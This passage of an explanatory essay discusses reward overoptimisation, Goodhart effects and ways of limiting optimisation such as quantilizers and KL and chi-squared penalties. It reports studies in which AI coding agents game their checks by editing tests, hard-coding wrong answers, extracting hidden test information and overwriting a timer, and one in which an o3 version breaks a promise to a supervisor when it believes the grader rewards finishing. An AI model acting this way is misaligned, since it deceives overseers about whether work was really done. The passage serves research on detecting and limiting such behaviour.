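Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. This doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to a human one. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

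The effect of model size is less settled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier results that seem to conflict. Under direct training, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. But in other experiments, more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. These results are compatible because in direct training the same network acts as both the chatbot and an implicit reward model, so a larger network also means a better proxy. When the proxy stays fixed, a more capable agent is better at finding the proxy's errors.

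*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for this. In the new paper's theoretical model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and they give no information about any others. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. So even if every answer suits every question, no policy can gain much more than σ√(2 log 2M), however hard it is optimised.

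The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose almost linearly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well. The peak rises slowly with more data, because increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

The theorem limits how high the peak can be, but it doesn't explain the fall that follows. The proxy in its construction estimates each answer's gold reward correctly given the data, as the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse does, so optimising it harder does no harm. The experiments also share some of the older study's limits. The judge is still a model, and Aouad and colleagues selected among answers that a chatbot had already written rather than training the chatbot.

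Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy as the chatbot changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if the curve starts afresh in each of k rounds:

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

A second round adds 0.69βd to the gold reward, and a third adds only 0.41βd. These diminishing gains are a calculation that rests on untested assumptions, although a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports them as a finding. The survey also describes the rise and fall of the gold reward as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

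### Passing the tests without doing the task

Developers now train many coding agents without a reward model. Instead, they reward the agent if its program passes a set of automated tests. A program gets the same result each time it is tested, but passing the tests is still a proxy for being correct.

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made this easy by altering the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the written task and report any test that contradicted it, so an agent that passed must have cheated, either by changing the tests or by deliberately writing code that gave the wrong answer.

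Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from two standard benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real repairs to large software projects, and LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems. In some versions they changed one expected result, and in others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The results for GPT-5, which had the highest cheating rate on the SWE-bench tasks, show how much depended on the setting:

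| Tasks | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one changed result | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict, with the option to stop and ask for human help | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one changed result | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser | 92% |
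| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict | 1% |

More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The SWE-bench figures are less exact than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports broken test files in 54 of the 348 tasks with one changed result and in 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests.

These rates describe what agents do when they can succeed only by cheating, so they don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found more recent rates on the LiveCodeBench tasks of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Ghosh allowed the agents to edit the tests, so these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's.

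*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that they are free to ignore, such as near-duplicate data placed where it gives away answers. The share of solutions that judges classified as reward hacking ranged from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6), and it was above 50% for five of the seven agents. Asking the agents to produce valid results lowered the average rate by only 6 percentage points, and it raised the rate for one of them. The large effect of strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench* therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

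Agents may also look for a shortcut where there is none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, after removing every trace of the real solutions and cutting off network access. Nearly every model still searched for the existing answer at some point, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and the searches were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so the study doesn't show how often it occurs in typical work.

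Gui believes that the models learned this habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The habit would then be a direct result of optimising a flawed proxy, but the study examines only finished models. A test would train the same model with and without such leaks, or for different lengths of time, and compare the results.

*ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence on the effect of pressure, though only during attempts at a task, not during training. Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average success on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised their cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory version, which had no honest solutions.

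### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to know how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The cheating included extracting hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

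| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which explains the very wide confidence interval. The lowest figure follows METR's standard method, but it depends on which attempts METR detected and classed as cheating. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

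None of the three ways of scoring a cheat shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task, but it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as a success equates passing the check with doing the work. Leaving it out would be fair if cheating were equally common on all tasks. But if cheating is concentrated on the hardest tasks, as Gui found elsewhere, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set and the estimate is too high.

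METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can inflate a score by choosing which results to publish, even if their models don't cheat. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

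In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten versions raised the expected leaderboard score by about 100 points. A lead of that size means winning about 64% of contests.

The reason the versions score differently determines how misleading such a gain is. If 27 versions are equally good and each takes part in 3,000 contests, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best will score about 13 points too high. A 100-point gain from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of the differences must be real. The winning version is then really more popular with voters, just as the top scorer on the aptitude test is more able than average.

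The ranking is still unfair to a company that submits one version and has to publish its score. Popularity with voters is also only a proxy for quality, and choosing among many versions optimises harder for that proxy. Singh and colleagues add that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers get.

Companies that appear in more contests also receive more data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received about 30%. When the researchers increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see a risk that models will fit the leaderboard instead of improving in general. But the model may have become better at the questions that voters ask, and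 we can't tell which happened from a test of the same kind. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

### When the checker makes no mistakes

If flaws in the checker cause these problems, fixing those flaws should prevent them. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also made the agents worse at honest tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, but they could still write code to satisfy a wrong test. A checker therefore has to be safe from tampering and accept only correct work.

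Formal proof comes close to this. A mathematician can write a theorem in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 at a hard theorem is correct. A human grader who accepts every correct proof and 1% of the flawed ones will accept about 11 of the 1,000, and about ten of those will be wrong. An exact checker accepts only the correct one. More attempts raise the chance of finding a proof without making the accepted proofs less reliable. If the goal is to prove the formal statement, ε in the 2ε bound is zero.

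Optimising hard against a proof checker such as Lean can produce real gains. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. The same approach can't be used to train a system to give helpful answers, because nobody can formally state what makes an answer helpful.

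Even in mathematics, the checker can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a hard claim easy or a true claim false. If a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and a strong search will probably find the short, worthless proof first. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. If a developer instead rewards a system for both translating and proving a problem, the system can earn the reward by making the statement easier.

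Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement says what was intended, but an expert often can by hand, because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The expert also has to judge whether the theorem is worth proving, since a system rewarded for every accepted theorem can earn rewards by proving thousands of trivial ones.

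## Does training produce the optimum of its objective at all?

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof against a checker that makes no mistakes, and it still failed on three of the six Olympiad problems. Even with a perfect objective, training may produce a system that falls well short of the best possible score.

### Three sources of error

Statisticians traditionally divided this shortfall into two parts, and Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third. Write L(f) for the average loss of a rule f over the cases it will meet in use, where a lower loss is better. Four rules matter:

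- f* is the best of all possible rules.
- f₁ is the best rule that the system can represent.
- f₂ is the representable rule with the lowest loss on the training data.
- f₃ is the rule that training actually returns.

The total shortfall is then

L(f₃) − L(f*) = [L(f₁) − L(f*)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₁)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₂)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of what the system can represent. The second is the estimation error, which comes from learning from a sample of cases. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from not fully minimising the loss on that sample.

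Suppose a program has to learn how many cans of paint a square panel needs from the length of its side. Panels with sides of 1, 2 and 3 metres are equally common and need 1, 4 and 9 cans. The loss is the squared error in the number of cans. Squaring the length would give a loss of zero, but this program can only multiply the length by a fixed number w.

The best w for all three sizes is about 2.57, with an average loss of 1.81. The training data contain one small panel and one large one, and for those two the best w is 2.8. Over all three sizes, 2.8 has an average loss of 2.05, which adds an estimation error of 0.24. Training starts at w = 0 and raises w gradually, so the optimisation error depends on where it stops:

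| Training stops at | Loss on training data | Loss in use | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2.0 | 5.00 | 3.33 | 1.28 |
| w = 2.6 | 2.00 | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| w = 2.8 | 1.80 | 2.05 | 0 |

The optimisation error is negative at 2.6. The program does worse on the training data at 2.6 than at 2.8, but better in use, because 2.6 happens to be close to the best value for all three sizes.

Developers usually can't reduce all three errors at once. A system that can represent more rules has a smaller approximation error, but often a larger estimation error, because more rules fit the same data. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) summarises Bottou and Bousquet's argument that when computing time is short, a rough optimisation on all the data can beat a precise one on part of it.

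For example, suppose the estimation error is 100,000 divided by the number of examples. The optimisation error starts at 1,000 and halves with each pass through the data, and the computer has time to process a million examples, counting repeats. With 20 passes through 50,000 examples, the optimisation error almost disappears, and the two errors add up to 2.0. With 13 passes through 77,000 examples, they add up to 1.4. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) uses similar reasoning to explain why a simple method that converges slowly on the training data can be more efficient. Developers may therefore stop short of the optimum on purpose.

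### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise reward. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David call the belief behind such descriptions the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. In its exact form, the assumption is that a trained model has the lowest average loss of any possible function over the cases it will be used on. They argue that this is false in all realistic settings, because models are finite, training data are limited and often biased, and no developer has unlimited computing power.

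This seems right, although the word "realistic" matters. A computer can work out the best move in every position of noughts and crosses, and a program that stores those moves satisfies its objective exactly. Nobody can do this for chess, let alone for conversation. The paper also assumes that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimisation error can be, as w = 2.6 shows. The total still can't be negative, and it is zero only if the approximation error is zero and the other two errors sum to zero.

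However, the assumption is so strict that its failure tells us little by itself. A chess program that plays a slightly inferior move once in a million games violates it. Maier, Maier and David need a larger discrepancy to support their next claim, that harmful overoptimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and developers therefore need to limit optimisation. They argue that people's preferences are complicated, so the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the objective leaves open, and that nobody can measure its tail.

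In the theorems they rely on, harm depends on how large the errors can get and how those errors vary with the true value. We can't infer either from the fact that the proxy and the true value differ. Not knowing whether the error distribution has a heavy tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

### When a small error stays small

If a system's loss is never negative and averages δ under training conditions, the share of cases with a loss of c or more is at most δ/c. For example, if the average loss is 0.01, at most one case in 10,000 can have a loss of 100 or more.

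If conditions change but no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as it was in training, the average loss is at most kδ. A small average error therefore stays fairly small unless the system starts to meet many cases that were very rare in training or absent from it. This can happen by accident, or because someone searches for the one bad case in 10,000 and then repeats it. If the new cases include a kind that never came up in training, no value of k is large enough and the bound does not apply.

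### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a failure of this sort in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. A program generated varied levels, but in training it always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

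The agent learned to play well. When the researchers tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the goal it appeared to pursue was wrong. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward, because the reward here was correct and the agent scored badly on it.

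On the training levels, running to the far right earns the same reward as going for the coin. Both rules could therefore be exact optima of the training objective, and no amount of extra training on the same levels would favour the coin. So the failure doesn't depend on a poor optimiser. The training data didn't determine which optimum the agent should learn, and the agent learned the one that was probably easier.

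In a second test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to check whether the agent had learned to head for the wall beside the coin. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. But a separate part of the system, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and these did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

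The failure was easy to reduce. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But developers have to know what to vary, which is harder when nobody has seen the failure.

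Like Marklund and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues think that a competent agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one. In CoinRun, the wrong goal only made the agent miss a coin. The experiment shows that a correct reward and successful training aren't enough to give an agent the intended goal, but we can't infer from it how often larger systems learn a harmful one.

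### Does reward become the goal?

If an agent can earn rewards for coins without learning to seek coins, it may not learn to seek reward either. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in response to people who thought reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers more or less by definition.

His argument starts from what reward does in training. In a basic version of the method he discusses, called policy gradient, each update changes the network's parameters θ by

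Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where a is the action that the agent took in situation s, π(a | s) is the probability its policy gave to that action, R is the reward that followed, and η is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. A positive reward pushes the parameters that way, and a larger reward pushes them further. Reward determines the size of the update, but nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or try to get more of it.

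Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those were about rubbish and bins. Later the robot may learn that the button controls its training. Turner sees no reason why it should then want to press the button, since doing so would strengthen button-pressing and could leave it caring less about rubbish. Many people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, even though they know the drugs would feel good.

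Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so the agents it produces may not want reward itself. In CoinRun, for example, selecting for reward also meant selecting for running to the right. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim in life. Some theorems guarantee that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

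So reward need not become the goal, but it still might. Turner originally argued, in part, that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. That doesn't hold for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner concedes this in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system whose main aim is the reward signal itself. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards opportunities to edit its own reward function. Claude edited the function in very few of about 33,000 trials.

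He also argues that the cheating seen in coding agents is different. An agent that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, but it hasn't necessarily tried to raise a number for its own sake.

Some commenters on the post doubt that this distinction matters much in practice. An agent that does whatever would get a high score from an intact reward function behaves almost exactly like one that wants the score, unless it gets a chance to alter the score directly. Another commenter disagrees, because developers who expected the second kind of agent would put much more effort into protecting the reward mechanism. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. One commenter mentions an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero.

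### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that seeks a high grade and one that does what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

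They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test. If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have assumed everyone else wanted the same thing.

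In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often as usual when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. But the other copy became far more honest, even though its documents portrayed OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would earn a high grade.

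Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The later versions sided with the grader more, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others. To check the method, they tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. On one choice of style, the grader's influence averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

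OpenAI reported in March 2026 that explicit reasoning about rewards and oversight had increased during this stage of o3's training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 also reasoned about graders without putting it into words. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a late version of o3 had to give a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked that transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

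These results are evidence against the claim that trained models ignore what earns reward. They don't refute Turner's narrower prediction, because the test can't be used to determine whether a model values a high grade in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Asking the model is unlikely to settle this. According to *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, nearly any question related to reward leads the model to reason at length about what the questioner wants it to think, and that reasoning can support almost any interpretation. The o3 results also come from unreleased versions tested mostly on coding tasks, and a model that follows the grader on those tasks may not do so in ordinary conversation.

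If a model does learn to follow its grader, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption comes closer to being true during training. This may not be an improvement, because such a model is more likely to find exploitable errors in the reward than one that has learned to help people.

### When falling short helps

The program that stopped at w = 2.6 did better in use than the exact optimum for its training data. This is common in machine learning, where fitting the training data too closely is called overfitting. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compares overfitting to Goodhart's law. The training loss is a proxy for the loss on new cases. Both fall at first, but later the loss on new cases may rise while the training loss keeps falling.

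Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day on average and wants a forecast for each weekday. The true averages for the weekdays differ from 100 by a standard deviation of 5, and sales on any single day differ from that weekday's average by a standard deviation of 10. The program has records from one week. It starts by forecasting 100 for every day, and training moves each forecast gradually towards that day's record. These are the squared errors to expect:

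| Distance moved towards the records | Error on the records | Error against the true averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 25 |
| One fifth | 80 | 20 |
| Half | 31 | 31 |
| All the way | 0 | 100 |

The exact optimum of the training objective matches every record and has four times the error of no training. The best place to stop is one fifth of the way there, the same fraction, 25/(25 + 100), that Bayes' rule gives in the earlier hiring example. Stopping early helps because most of the variation in the records is noise. With 100 weeks of records, matching each weekday's average exactly would leave an error of 1, and stopping at the best point would reduce it only to 0.96.

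A perfect fit to the training data can be harmless, even when data are scarce. Sohl-Dickstein fitted curves to ten points. A model with 4 parameters missed some of the points but followed the trend. A model with 10 parameters passed through all of them but swung wildly in between. A model with 10,000 parameters also passed through them all but stayed smooth. When many rules fit the data perfectly, performance on new data depends largely on which one training produces. Training produced a good rule for this curve but a bad one in CoinRun.

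Overfitting is also easier to detect than a flawed reward. Developers can set aside some of the data, test the model on it during training, and stop when the loss there starts to rise. This works because the loss on that data estimates the loss in actual use. But a reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them on new questions too, so using it to score answers to new questions would not show when to stop.

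## How much optimisation is right, and can the limit be known in advance?

If developers can't tell from the proxy when to stop optimising, they can limit how far the system departs from behaviour that people already trust. Several methods do this by comparing the system with a reference policy. They measure the departure differently, so they prevent different harms.

### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

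In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, quotes her example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would choose the trade with the highest expected profit. A quantilizer ranks the trades that a reference policy might make by expected profit and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the reference policy copies careful human traders and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of the trades they might make.

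Write D(a) for the probability that the reference policy takes action a, Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) for the harm that the proxy overlooks, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and therefore

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million choices. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000, even if that action has the highest proxy score, in which case a maximiser would take it every time. The bound holds however heavy the tail of the proxy's error is, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

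Best-of-n sampling offers similar protection. The chance that an action appears in n draws is at most n·D(a), so the expected harm rises at most n-fold. This limit is reassuring when n is 10, but not when n is 60,000.

The guarantee covers a single choice. Over 10,000 independent choices, a one-in-10,000 risk per choice gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% for the reference policy. If an agent picks from the top 1% at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10²⁰ times as likely. The designer can avoid this by ranking whole plans instead of single steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions in environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes the costs are independent and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

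The drawback is that excellent actions also stay rare. If the reference policy makes a brilliant trade once in a billion choices, the quantilizer makes it at most once in ten million.

### Choosing the fraction

A designer has to choose q, and the best choice depends on how dangerous the reference policy is. Suppose the proxy scores of its actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a disaster costs 50. If disasters happen once in a million choices, their expected cost is 0.00005, and the quantilizer's guaranteed value is

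(1 − q/2) − 0.00005/q.

The first part of the guarantee is the average score in the top fraction q. The guarantee is highest, at 0.99, when q is 0.01. If disasters actually happen once in a thousand choices, the best q is about 0.32, with a guarantee of 0.68. A designer who keeps q at 0.01 could then end up with −4.0, while copying the reference policy would give 0.45.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also takes its threshold as given, and its open questions include when an agent could adjust that threshold through experience. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but we would need about three million records without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one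 in a million. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it may also cause a crash when thousands of copies of a program make it at once.

The bound also assumes that everything the proxy leaves out is harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to proxies that also leave out benefits, worth up to b per action. The guarantee then falls by a further (1 − q)b/q, or 99 when q is 0.01 and b is 1, because benefits in the other 99% of the reference policy's actions can offset severe harms in the top 1% and make the policy look safe on average. If the missing benefits have no upper limit, quantilization gives no guarantee, and only copying the reference policy does.

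Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the proxy differed from the true objective. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, the strictest quantilizer did much better with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and they had few examples to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four games.

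### What a KL penalty allows

Chatbot developers more often use a KL penalty. Training then maximises

average proxy score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and a larger β keeps the new policy closer to it. The best policy for this objective gives each reply x a probability proportional to π₀(x)·e^(U(x)/β), where U is the proxy score.

This works well if the error X is independent of the true value V and both are normally distributed. Since U = V + X, the factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), so the penalty reweights value and error separately. If V and X start with averages of zero and variances a and b, their new averages are a/β and b/β. Lowering β therefore raises the average true value as well as the average error.

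However, KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a policy can make a rare action far more likely while the divergence stays small, if it still takes that action only occasionally. Raising the chance of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in ten gives a divergence of about 1.06. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 but never raises that chance above one in 10,000.

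Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors this weakness has no limit. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. Take a new policy that behaves in the same way, except that it chooses an action with an error above t with probability 100/t. Its average proxy score is about 150 higher, whatever the value of t:

| t | Chance of such an action, reference policy | Chance, new policy | KL divergence |
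|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.00001% | 0.000005 |

The last policy differs from the reference policy in only one choice in ten million. The general theorem is that if the proxy score has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any gain in proxy score, however large, and any KL limit, however small, some policy achieves the gain within the limit. If the true value has a light tail, a policy with a divergence close to zero can barely change it, however much the proxy score rises. If the proxy score instead follows a bell curve, raising its average by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2, so a gain of 150 standard deviations would require at least 11,250.

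The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty the proxy score and the divergence would more likely both grow, which could still increase the true value. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do. Once the proxy score is large, making rare errors more extreme raises it more than giving good answers the rest of the time.

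They tested an existing reward model and did not find this. If 1% of a chatbot's answers used the highest-scoring text they could find, its divergence would be 13.35 and its reward would rise by less than 0.03. Picking the best of 1.7 million answers has about the same divergence and would raise the reward far more.

A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, a common practice for Atari games according to Kwa and colleagues. But a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

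### A penalty for rare departures

Another measure of departure, the chi-squared divergence, averages the change in probability itself rather than its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ( π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 ).

The χ² divergence is about 10⁷, 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ for the three policies in the table above, so the policies that are almost identical to the reference by KL divergence are the furthest from it by χ² divergence. If the error has a finite variance, its average can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, even when its tail is heavy.

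Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to limit reward hacking. They base their definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. A traffic planner, for example, may use average speed as a proxy for short journeys because the two go together in ordinary driving. A correlated proxy is therefore one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that come up under the reference policy, though it may be badly wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition avoids the strictness of Skalse and colleagues' version, under which nearly every useful proxy is hackable.

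Write G for the gain in true reward over the reference policy and Ĝ for the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( Ĝ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Put both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder Z, which also has standard deviation 1.
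2. When the policy changes, the average of Z can rise by at most √χ².
3. So Ĝ is at most r·G + √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

The required correlation rises quickly with optimisation pressure. Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve and a quantilizer makes a single choice. For the bound to guarantee that it does no worse than the reference policy, the correlation must be at least this high:

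| Fraction kept | Proxy gain Ĝ | √χ² | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 9.9 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 31.6 | 0.994 |

These figures are for the worst case, so a weaker proxy may well work. But a designer can get a guarantee only if the optimisation is mild or the proxy is very good.

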